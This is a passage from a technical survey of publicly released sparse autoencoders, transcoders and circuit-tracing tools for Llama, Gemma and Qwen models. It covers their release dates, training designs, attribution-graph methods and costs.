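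The upload date of the second set can mislead because only one of its 17 SAEs had finished training. EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024) went up on 12 July and covers the token embeddings, the odd-numbered layers from 1 to 29, and layer 24. On 16 July EleutherAI added the finished SAE for layer 24. It described the other 16 as early checkpoints of a run still in progress and promised updates, but ten months later the repository had no new files.

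For Llama 3.1 8B, EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* doubled the width and used a loss called MultiTopK, which also measures reconstruction error with more latents allowed than the target number. This lets the user choose a sparser or denser description after training, whereas a plain TopK SAE works well only near the $k$ it was trained with. The set covers the residual stream and the MLP at layers 23 and 29, so researchers can use it to study those two layers closely but not to trace what happens between them.

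### What is in Llama Scope

Llama Scope was the first of these releases to cover every layer of a Llama model. It consists of 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B base, which has 32 layers. Each layer has dictionaries at four places, in two widths:

- the residual stream after the layer
- the attention output
- the MLP output
- the MLP as a whole, where the dictionary is a transcoder.

This gives $32 \times 4 \times 2 = 256$, of which 64 are transcoders. Gemma Scope had transcoders only for its smallest model.

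The widths are 32,768 and 131,072 latents, or 8 and 32 times the length of the activation. The whole suite therefore has $128 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072)$ latents, about 21 million, compared with about 34 million in Gemma Scope. Each dictionary has two weight matrices, so at 4 bytes per number a narrow one takes $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32{,}768 \times 4$ bytes, or 1 GiB, and a wide one takes 4 GiB. All 256 take about 640 GiB, which a university group can easily store and share. Storing the activations needed to train them would have been much harder.

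OpenMOSS trained the dictionaries on text from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, and changed the TopK design in three ways.

Llama Scope's first change to TopK is to multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction before ranking. Standard TopK ranks latents by value alone, which works if all decoder directions have length 1 but not if training can change their lengths. Suppose one latent has value 2 and a decoder direction of length 3, and another has value 5 and a direction of length 1. The first adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstruction, and the second adds one of length 5. With $k=1$, Llama Scope keeps the first, whereas standard TopK keeps the second.

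The group's second change is to convert each TopK dictionary to JumpReLU after training. Under TopK, a latent with value 5 can be on for one token and off for another where $k$ other latents are stronger. JumpReLU uses a fixed threshold, so whether a latent is on depends only on its own value, which makes it easier to say what the latent responds to.

The third change is a schedule for $k$. Training starts with many more active latents than the target and gradually lowers the number, which gives more latents a chance to learn a useful direction before fewer can be active.

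### Do wider dictionaries find new features?

OpenMOSS trained SAEs of two widths at every site, so it could also study whether the extra latents of a wide SAE represent anything new, a question about feature splitting that Lieberum and colleagues had left open.

The directions of the latents give some evidence. Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent with direction $(1,0)$, and a wider one has three with directions $(0.96, 0.28)$, $(0.96, -0.28)$ and $(0,1)$. The first two each have a dot product of 0.96 with the old direction, so they look like more specific versions of it. The third has a dot product of 0 and describes something the narrow dictionary could not represent.

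OpenMOSS analysed the geometry of its latents and concluded that feature splitting leads to new features. This is a reason to train wide dictionaries, but the model may not use a direction as a separate concept even if it is far from all those in a narrower dictionary.

### Base-model SAEs and chat

Llama Scope is a suite for a base model, and the group's evaluation included fine-tuned models and longer texts. Goodfire had already tried something similar with Llama 3 8B. Its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on a non-chat model or on web text had interesting features that carried over less well to chat. Goodfire suspects that many of the features that drive a chatbot's behaviour occur on the special tokens that mark out a conversation. An SAE that never trained on those tokens would miss those features.

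This is compatible with the good transfer results for Gemma 2, because Lieberum and colleagues measured loss and variance averaged over many tokens, while Goodfire looked for latents that change what the model does. An SAE could reconstruct nearly everything and still lack the few latents that make a reply formal or evasive. However, Goodfire's finding is partly a qualitative impression, and the company doesn't publish numbers for the comparison.

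OpenMOSS later released Llama Scope R1, which Neuronpedia lists as SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on text written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. The original Llama Scope dictionaries would run on the distilled model because the two 8B models have activations of the same length, but OpenMOSS trained new ones. Neuronpedia gives no date for them, so the delay for this model is unknown.

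### What Goodfire released

Goodfire first offered its SAEs as part of a product. On 25 September 2024 it opened a chat interface to Llama 3 8B Instruct in which users could turn latents up or down. In December it offered Llama 3.3 70B through a paid API, and *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes the work. Neither the chat interface nor the API counts as a dictionary release, because users could not download the SAE weights. In January 2025 Goodfire released the weights of its SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the SAE for the original Llama 3 8B Instruct is not among the public models on its Hugging Face account.

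The released SAEs are for the residual stream at layer 19 of the 8B model and layer 50 of the 70B, with L0s of 91 and 121, respectively. The January announcement gives no FVU or delta loss, so readers can't use it to compare the SAEs' reconstruction with Llama Scope's.

Goodfire used the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty for its first SAE, although TopK and JumpReLU scored better on the usual measures. It was concerned that those two designs produce some latents that are active on a very large share of tokens, and investigating this would have delayed the preview. It trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains one million conversations between people and chatbots. It also tried adding other chat data and web text. This produced more varied latents but also more dead ones, and the live ones seemed less useful for changing the model's behaviour.

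A side effect of the L1 penalty was what Goodfire calls echo features, several latents that respond to nearly the same input. The toy dictionary from the first section shows why the penalty allows this. One latent with direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and value 5 rebuilds the activation $(3,4)$ at a penalty of 5. Two copies with value 2.5 each give the same result at the same penalty, so the loss does not discourage the copy. Goodfire found that strengthening one copy usually produced the behaviour, but suppressing it often meant turning down several latents.

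### How well the labels and the steering worked

Claude, a language model, wrote the labels for Goodfire's latents from examples of text that activated them. Goodfire then tested the labels by giving a model one label and four passages, only one of which activated the latent. The other three came from latents with the most similar labels, so a vague label would not be enough to identify the right passage. Goodfire says the labels were specific enough to distinguish even similar features. But it also says that many of the most influential latents are active on punctuation or special tokens, and that Claude tended to describe the token itself instead of the information about the conversation that the model stores there.

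Goodfire also tested steering, which means changing a latent's value while the model writes. It kept the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, as in the cleaner edit described in the first section. In one test on Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the value of a latent for talking like a pirate and asked the model about the Andromeda galaxy. Claude scored the replies for coherence and pirate style.

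| Steering strength | Effect on the reply |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | a few pirate phrases |
| about 0.5 | the style shifts fully |
| 0.6 | most facts still correct, but not the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | many facts wrong, with sizes and speeds in nautical units |
| 1.4 | every factual claim wrong, but the score stays high |

The latent clearly affects style, so its label is at least partly right. But the edit also damaged the model's recall of facts, and Goodfire does not know how. The high score at 1.4 is a reason for caution about the automated judge, which was not instructed to check facts. Some other latents with similar labels had little or no effect when Goodfire changed them. Goodfire guesses that the model spreads some features over several layers, so an edit at one layer reaches only part of each.

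### What Goodfire withheld

Goodfire says it deleted approximately 30% of the latents from its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% from its Llama 3.3 70B SAE before publishing them. It did this for moderation, but notes that both figures include dead latents. The figures are therefore upper limits on the share of harmful latents, which could be much smaller. Dead latents may account for most of the gap between the two figures, since Goodfire trained both SAEs on chat data.

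Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which the SAEs had learned from the chat dataset. Goodfire wrote that publishing SAEs for models of this kind doesn't meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models are not capable enough. It did not claim that deleting the latents prevented serious misuse.

The deletions matter most to safety researchers. Someone studying how Llama represents a violent request may find that the relevant latent was removed, which leaves its contribution in the reconstruction error, where nobody can label it. Goodfire offers the removed latents to safety researchers who ask by email.

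The download also lacked the labels. The model card for Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* refers readers to the company's software service for them, but Goodfire deprecated its SAE demo and API in February 2026. Both SAEs were still on Goodfire's Hugging Face account in June 2026. Neuronpedia had already added its own pages on the 70B SAE's latents in autumn 2025, when it called Llama 3.3 its biggest model yet.

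### The models that nobody covered

Most of this work was on the 8B models. Besides the releases above, the Hugging Face collection *Sparse Auto-Encoders (SAEs) for Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the user dlouapre, includes another set for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from Andy Arditi, last updated in May 2025.

Llama 3.2 1B is also well covered for its size. The same collection has EleutherAI's SAEs and transcoders for it, last updated on 26 January 2025, so the delay was at most 123 days. Other researchers have released a cross-layer transcoder for the model. *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)*, an undated third-party set, covers all 16 layers of the instruction-tuned version with 32,768 latents each. The set is 8.1 GiB, roughly an eightieth the size of Llama Scope, which helps explain why small models attract people who work on their own.

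These lists include dictionaries for only one 70B model, Llama 3.3, and only for one of its layers. They include none for the 70B versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

Neuronpedia's list of October 2026, Goodfire's account as of June 2026 and dlouapre's collection include no dictionary for Llama 3.1 405B or for any Llama 4 model, the generation that Meta released in April 2025. One may exist in a little-known repository. If not, the delay had reached 806 days for the 405B model and 550 days for Llama 4 by 7 October 2026.

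Cost is part of the explanation for the 405B model. Each of its activation vectors has 16,384 numbers, so saving one layer's activations for 8 billion tokens would take about 477 TiB, more than four times as much as for Gemma 2 9B. But computing activations during training avoids this storage, and Goodfire published an SAE for DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, in 2025. A well-funded group could probably have trained an SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, but by the time such groups were training SAEs at that scale, they could spend the money on newer models.

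## Transcoders for tracing computation in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3

Most of the suites described so far consist of SAEs. Transcoders were released on a different schedule, partly because people mainly want them to trace a computation from the prompt to the answer. This requires a transcoder for every MLP in the model and software to connect the layers.

Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits through transcoders in GPT-2 small in 2024, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* did so in the same model with a mixture of SAEs and transcoders. Most later work uses the method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in *Circuit Tracing* on 27 March 2025. They applied it to a small research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, neither of which is open. By then, Gemma Scope's transcoders for Gemma 2 2B had been public for eight months.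 Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that many libraries could train dictionaries at the time, but only one could find circuits.

### From a prompt to a graph

An attribution graph shows which latents led a model to a particular next token. Drawing one requires dividing each result among its causes, which is only straightforward if the causes add up. In a language model they don't, because the MLPs are nonlinear, and so are the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on each earlier token. The model also rescales its vectors at every layer by an amount that depends on the vectors themselves.

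Transcoders replace the MLPs. For the other two, the researcher records the attention patterns and scaling factors on one prompt and holds them fixed. What is left of attention is linear, because it multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and a fixed weight and adds the result to another token's vector. The steps are then:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the scaling factors and the active latents at every token.
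2. At every layer and token, subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output. The remainder becomes an error node, which the graph treats as a fixed input with no causes of its own.
3. Choose the outputs to explain. The library of Hanna and colleagues takes the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
4. For each output and each active latent, compute the direct effect of every earlier node.
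5. Prune the graph, label the latents that remain, and group those that do the same job.

With the error nodes added back, the transcoder version gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

For a latent $s$ with value $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, the direct effect on a later latent $t$ with encoder direction $e_t$ is

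$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; d_s^{\top} J\, e_t,$$

where $J$ combines all the fixed routes from one to the other, through the residual stream and through attention. On a single token with no attention involved, $J$ changes nothing and the formula is the dot product from the first section, where one latent contributed 3 to another. Suppose the later latent sits on a different token, and an attention head copies the vector there unchanged with weight 0.5. The contribution is then 1.5. If other latents contribute 3 and an error node 0.5, the total is 5, and a latent with threshold 4.5 fires. One backward pass through the model gives all the contributions to a target at once, so the cost grows with the number of active latents.

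Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their research model completed with "DAG". The graph had clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" had hardly any influence. They suspect the word matters mainly through the attention patterns. OpenMOSS has since trained dictionaries for attention too, and Neuronpedia offers graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that include them.

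### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$. Its powers describe longer paths ($A^2$ covers paths with two steps, and so on), so the total influence of each node on every other is

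$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The pruning step ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence, and then prunes the edges between them with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. In one acronym example, the standard setting left 55 nodes and a looser setting left 236.

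Two scores computed from the same matrix measure how much of the computation the latents account for. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through latents alone. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes.

A long chain of latents can have a poor replacement score even if each step is well explained, because the unexplained shares accumulate along the path. For example, in a graph with one word, one latent and one output, suppose the latent gets 3 from the word and 1 from an error node, and the output gets 6 from the latent and 2 from another error node. Each step is 75% explained, so completeness is 0.75, but the replacement score is only $0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.56$.

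### Cross-layer transcoders

Long chains are common with ordinary per-layer transcoders, because models often strengthen the same information at layer after layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with one latent that writes to all the later MLP outputs. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

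$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the latents that read from layer $\ell'$.

On their research model, with 10 million latents in each case, the average path length on one prompt was 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 for the CLT's graph and 0.78 for the per-layer graph, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The path lengths come close to explaining the gap in replacement scores, since $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, although the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

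The shorter paths have a drawback. If the real model does pass the information from layer to layer, the CLT's graph hides this.

CLTs are also much larger than per-layer transcoders. In a model with $L$ layers, $m$ latents per layer and $n$-dimensional activations, a set of per-layer transcoders has $L$ encoder matrices and $L$ decoder matrices, each with $mn$ weights. A CLT has the same $L$ encoder matrices but $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices, because the latents at each layer have a separate decoder for that layer and every later one. Its decoder weights therefore grow with the square of the number of layers, and the CLT is $(L+3)/4$ times the size of a per-layer set with the same number of latents.

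The table applies this to the public CLTs for three models. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes a modified copy of the library, lists the Gemma and Llama sets by their total number of latents. In *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*, Hanna and Piotrowski label a Gemma set "98k", which fits the larger Gemma set if latents are counted per layer. The Qwen3 set comes from *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance.

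| Model | Layers | Latents per layer | Weights, per-layer version | Weights, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion | 10 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B (426K) | 26 | 16,384 | 2.0 billion | 14 billion |
| Gemma 2 2B (2.5M) | 26 | 98,304 | 12 billion | 85 billion |
| Qwen3 8B base | 36 | 32,768 | 9.7 billion | 94 billion |

Even the smaller Gemma CLT has over five times as many weights as the model it describes.

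### The release dates

Anthropic announced the open library circuit-tracer on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in the company's fellowship programme, and Neuronpedia provided a website where people can make graphs without installing anything. The library came out 63 days after the circuit-tracing method and 302 days after Gemma Scope's transcoders.

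The first version supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with per-layer transcoders. A later joint post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations added Qwen3 4B and announced "several pre-trained CLTs" (cross-layer transcoders). Neuronpedia dates its announcement of the joint work to 6 August 2025, which is the date used in the table. The joint post doesn't specify which models the CLTs were for, so the CLT dates for Gemma and Llama are less certain than the others.

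In a paper of 9 November 2025, Hanna and colleagues reported support for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their Qwen3 transcoders cover five sizes from 0.6B to 14B and have up to 163,840 latents per layer. Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025.

| Model | Weights public | Transcoders public | Delay | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31 July 2024 | Gemma Scope, 31 July 2024 | 0 days | per-layer |
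| Gemma 2 2B | 31 July 2024 | about 6 August 2025 | about 371 days | cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 September 2024 | circuit-tracer, by 29 May 2025 | at most 246 days | per-layer |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 September 2024 | about 6 August 2025 | about 315 days | cross-layer |
| Qwen3 4B | 29 April 2025 | by 6 August 2025 | at most 99 days | per-layer |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 8B, 14B | 29 April 2025 | by 9 November 2025 | at most 194 days | per-layer |
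| Qwen3 8B base | 29 April 2025 | Zhuo and colleagues, 9 November 2026 | about 559 days | cross-layer |

EleutherAI's transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B were public by January 2025. The later circuit-tracer set for that model also worked with a public tool for drawing graphs. The delay for per-layer transcoders was shorter for Qwen3 than for Llama, probably because the training recipe and the library already existed when Qwen3 came out.

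The library itself does little to limit model size. Transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. It can run Gemma 2 2B on Google Colab's free GPUs. Before the library's release, the largest model in open-source circuit work had 2 billion parameters, according to Hanna and colleagues.

### What the graphs showed in small models

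The best-known example on Gemma 2 2B is the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In the graph, latents for Texas activate first and feed latents that promote saying "Austin". Other paths go directly from Dallas to Austin. The model therefore uses both the intermediate step through Texas and a shortcut, which its output alone could not have shown.

Llama 3.2 1B has latents that track where a clause ends. In a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", the clause could end after "file", with "he was arrested" coming next, or after "changed", with "was discarded" coming next. When researchers changed these latents, the model continued the sentence differently.

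Other graphs are harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models use latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" alongside latents for the right ending. Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. Arithmetic raises a similar doubt. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but the graphs show latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Training rewards a transcoder for matching the MLP's output with few latents, not for representing the helix as a whole.

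A graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but researchers would have to compare many graphs to identify a general method for addition.

Researchers test a graph by changing latents in the real model. If latent A feeds B, which feeds C, then suppressing A will nearly always weaken B, because the edge from A to B already measures that effect with the attention patterns fixed. The effects on C and on the output are the informative results. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts from their research model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a latent's influence in the graph and its effect on later latents. That is good support for using the graphs to generate hypotheses. However, setting a latent to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, and they had to set it to a negative multiple of its original value.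 They think the graphs capture real mechanisms incompletely.

Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits in the small open models. In a harsher test, Ameisen and colleagues removed the error nodes altogether and replaced all the MLPs in their research model with its largest CLT. The most likely next token stayed the same on only half the prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. A later section discusses evidence that many transcoder latents copy single neurons.

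### Cross-layer transcoders for larger models

Zhuo and colleagues have released a CLT for the 8B base model of Qwen3, so public CLTs no longer stop at models with 2 billion parameters. The PyPI page also lists one for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, without an upload date. By March 2025, Anthropic had trained CLTs with up to 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the method could already handle a production model, but Anthropic kept them private.

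Cost explains some of the delay for larger open models, though less than the table of sizes suggests. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, and one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours. At $3 per hour, that is about $630 and $11,500, which many research groups could afford.

Fitting the CLT into memory is harder. The 9B version would have about 400 billion weights, or 1.6 terabytes at 4 bytes each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill 20 chips, and training needs much more memory than that. The chips must also exchange data constantly. A CLT needs about as much arithmetic per chip as per-layer transcoders but $L$ times the network traffic. Per-layer transcoders avoid most of these problems and still give usable graphs. In tests on GPT-2 by Lindsey and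 colleagues, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with about the same number of weights, but not dramatically.

Zhuo and colleagues reduced the traffic by keeping the 360 strongest latents for each token, a total counted across all 36 layers of their CLT, so each chip sends only those. On 128 chips, this cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. If a step covers 8,192 tokens, as their training description suggests, the run of 3.2 billion tokens takes about 39 hours, or 4,900 chip-hours.

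Sharing one budget of latents across all layers also improves the fit, because some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. When every layer had 10 latents, FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. With the shared budget, the middle layers got more latents and average FVU fell from 27.6% to 27.1%. Completeness was 0.90. The replacement score over 100 prompts rose from 0.58 to 0.62, so more than a third of the influence on the output still passed through error nodes.

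Larger dictionaries would lower FVU only slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that FVU falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of latents, so doubling $m$ lowers it by about 11%. If this held far beyond the sizes they tested, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many latents. They used 32,768 latents per layer and say training costs kept them from using more.

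## Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind followed Gemma Scope with a second developer-made suite, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models. It has transcoders for every layer of every model it covers, whereas the first suite had them for only one model. The delay between the release of the models and the release of the suite was also much longer.

### The dates

Google announced Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025 (Farabet and Warkentin, *Introducing Gemma 3*, 2025) in sizes of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Google introduces the Gemma 3 family of accessible lightweight models*, 2025). It added a 270-million-parameter model on 14 August (Lacombe and Kenealy, *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, 2025). McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2 for all five sizes on 19 December 2025.

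| Gemma 3 size | Layers | Weights public | Gemma Scope 2 public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 18 | 14 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 127 days |
| 1B | 26 | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 282 days |
| 4B | 34 | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 282 days |
| 12B | 48 | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 282 days |
| 27B | 62 | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 282 days |

The technical paper has the date 16 September 2025 on its first page, 94 days before the release. The delay does not end on that date, because nobody could download the dictionaries yet. The paper's reference list includes work from October 2025, so the team was still editing it after September.

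The delay given for the 1B model may be too long. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes SAEs for every residual-stream layer of Gemma 3 1B, made by participants in MATS, a research training programme. If they published the SAEs before December 2025, the delay was shorter. Gemma Scope 2 does not cover Gemma 3n, a version for phones and similar devices that Google released in the summer of 2025.

### What is in the suite

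The suite covers ten models, a base and an instruction-tuned version of each of the five sizes. In every layer of each model, the team trained SAEs at the same three sites as in Gemma Scope, plus transcoders for the MLP. It also trained a wider range of dictionaries at four layers in each model, located 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through.

| Part of the suite | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
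|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs and transcoders | every layer | 16,000 and 262,000 | 10 and 100 |
| SAEs and transcoders, wider range | four layers | 16,000 to 262,000, and 1 million for the residual stream | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Crosscoders | the same four layers together | 64,000 to 1 million | 50 and 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, 270M and 1B only | all layers together | 256,000 and 512,000 | 50 and 150 |

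The first row alone amounts to 20 dictionaries per layer, or about 7,500 for the 376 layers of the ten models. Gemma Scope had SAEs at 74 layers. Coverage grew most for the largest model and for chat models. Gemma Scope 2 covers all 62 layers of both versions of Gemma 3 27B, while Gemma Scope covered three layers of the base version of Gemma 2 27B.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the SAEs at the four selected layers, with an L0 of 30 to 60, for finding features connected to a behaviour. The all-layer sets don't include that L0 range. For tracing circuits, it recommends the all-layer transcoders, with only 16,000 latents if necessary, because graphs for the larger models take a lot of compute. At launch, the online platform Neuronpedia was still adding support for circuit tracing with the new dictionaries.

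### Why 282 days and not 34

McDougall and colleagues don't explain the timing. They write that the engineering was harder than for Gemma Scope because the suite has more single-layer dictionaries and because multi-layer ones are difficult to train and evaluate. The link between this difficulty and the longer delay is an inference, as are the other explanations below.

The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. But volume alone is a weak explanation for the delay. Different layers can be trained at the same time on different chips, so training more layers takes longer only if chips are scarce. The team could also have published the dictionaries for the smaller models first, much as EleutherAI published SAEs that were still in training.

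The order of the work may have mattered more. The team made the chat SAEs by fine-tuning base-model SAEs and built the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, so the base-model SAEs and single-layer dictionaries had to come first. The 270M model also came out 155 days after the others, so a single release for all five sizes could hardly have come earlier than that.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also mentions that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs, for reasons covered in a later section. The paper's statement of contributions credits McDougall with most of the project. Both facts are consistent with a small, slow project, but neither shows that staffing determined the release date.

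The two delays also measure different things, because the suite released 34 days after Gemma 2 had only partial coverage. The developer released a full suite for Gemma 3 27B 282 days after the model's release, but has not released one for Gemma 2 27B.

### Controlling how often latents are active

Gemma Scope's SAEs paid a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active latent, so the team found out what L0 a given $\lambda$ produced only by training. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues chose a target $L_0^*$ in advance and penalised the distance from it:

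$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\big(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^*\big)^2.$$

The penalty pushes latents to switch off with a strength equal to its slope, $4\lambda(\|f(x)\|_0 - L_0^*)/L_0^*$. With a target of 50, the slope is $4\lambda$ at 100 active latents, $0.8\lambda$ at 60 and zero at 50. At 40 it is $-0.8\lambda$, so the penalty encourages more active latents. McDougall and colleagues say that the slope at twice the target should roughly match the constant slope of the earlier penalty. The printed formula gives four times that value, probably because of an error in the constant, which only changes what a given value of $\lambda$ means.

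An SAE with an average L0 of 50 can still have a few latents that are active on a large share of tokens. These latents are hard to name, and they were the reason Goodfire kept the older ReLU design for its first SAE. A latent's frequency is its contribution to the average L0, so the method that trains JumpReLU thresholds can also penalise frequency directly. The team added a second penalty that applies only to high-frequency latents. In a test of the residual-stream SAEs on 50,000 passages, an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

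It is less clear how much this helps people understand the latents. In an automated test, a language model wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to identify which passages in a shuffled list activated the latent. Frequent latents in the Gemma 3 1B SAEs scored only slightly lower than rare ones. The penalty could also do harm, because if the model uses some direction on most tokens, the SAE has to divide it among several latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

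### Matryoshka training

An SAE latent can also fail to activate on some examples of the concept it represents, a problem called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "animal" with the direction $(1,0)$ and "dog" with $(0,1)$. A cat gives the activation $(1,0)$ and a dog, which is also an animal, gives $(1,1)$. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs two active latents for the dog. The sparsity penalty is lower if the dog latent instead has the direction $(0.71,0.71)$, because it can then reconstruct the dog's activation alone. The animal latent then stays off for dogs, so a researcher using it to detect animals would miss them.

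Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \|x - \hat{x}_{m_k}\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty},$$

where $\hat{x}_{m_k}$ uses only the first $m_k$ latents. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the animal latent. If the latent is on for a dog, the small dictionary returns $(1,0)$ and its squared error is 1. If the latent is off, the error is 2. Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the error, so with a fixed price per latent it pays only if $\lambda$ is above 1.

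A very small inner dictionary can also blend two concepts in one latent. If it must rebuild one cat and one dog with a single latent, the best direction is about $(0.85,0.53)$, which gives a total squared error of 0.38, compared with 1 for the pure animal direction. The nested sizes are therefore a compromise. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* reports using narrower inner dictionaries, with larger steps between them, than the original work on the method, to make the highest-frequency features easier to study.

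McDougall and colleagues tested whether the first latents are active more often than later ones, as expected because every nested dictionary uses them. This was true in the residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, though the latents are not in strict order of frequency. The result indicates that the training worked as intended, but it doesn't measure absorption, for which the team relies on earlier work. The team lists whether Matryoshka SAEs also help with feature splitting as an open problem.

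### Skip transcoders

A plain transcoder has to use latents even for the parts of an MLP's computation that are simply linear. A skip transcoder handles these parts with an extra matrix that connects the input directly to the output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

If an MLP takes a single number $x$ and outputs $0.5x + \max(0, x-3)$, a skip transcoder can set $W_{\text{skip}}$ to 0.5 and needs one latent, active only when $x$ is above 3. At $x=5$ the skip term gives 2.5 and the latent gives 2, for the correct total of 4.5. At $x=2$ the latent is inactive and the skip term gives the correct output, 1. A plain transcoder would need two more latents to reproduce the $0.5x$ term, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

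Transcoders trained with the skip matrix had lower FVU at the same L0 than those trained without it, in both the single-layer and cross-layer designs. They also gave more compact attribution graphs. On the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", graphs for the instruction-tuned 1B model needed fewer latents to reach a given share of the influence on the output. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls the skip connections "strictly beneficial".

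That conclusion is about reconstruction and graph size. McDougall and colleagues also argue that attributions become cleaner, because the latents can be devoted to what the MLP adds beyond a linear map. But the computation that passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no latents to label, so graphs may be smaller partly because the latents no longer represent some of the computation.

### Training on chat transcripts and on the model's predictions

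For the chat SAEs, McDougall and colleagues used conversations instead of the pretraining documents of the first suite. They took user prompts from the public datasets OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M and generated the replies with the Gemma 3 models.

They then fine-tuned each base-model SAE on the transcripts instead of training a new one. This is faster, and it lets researchers compare the two versions of an SAE latent by latent. It assumes that a chat model mostly reuses the base model's features. The team's earlier transfer experiments support this assumption, but Goodfire's experience with Llama 3 is a reason to doubt it. McDougall and colleagues do not compare their SAEs with ones trained on chat from the start, so it is hard to tell how many chat-specific features the fine-tuned SAEs miss.

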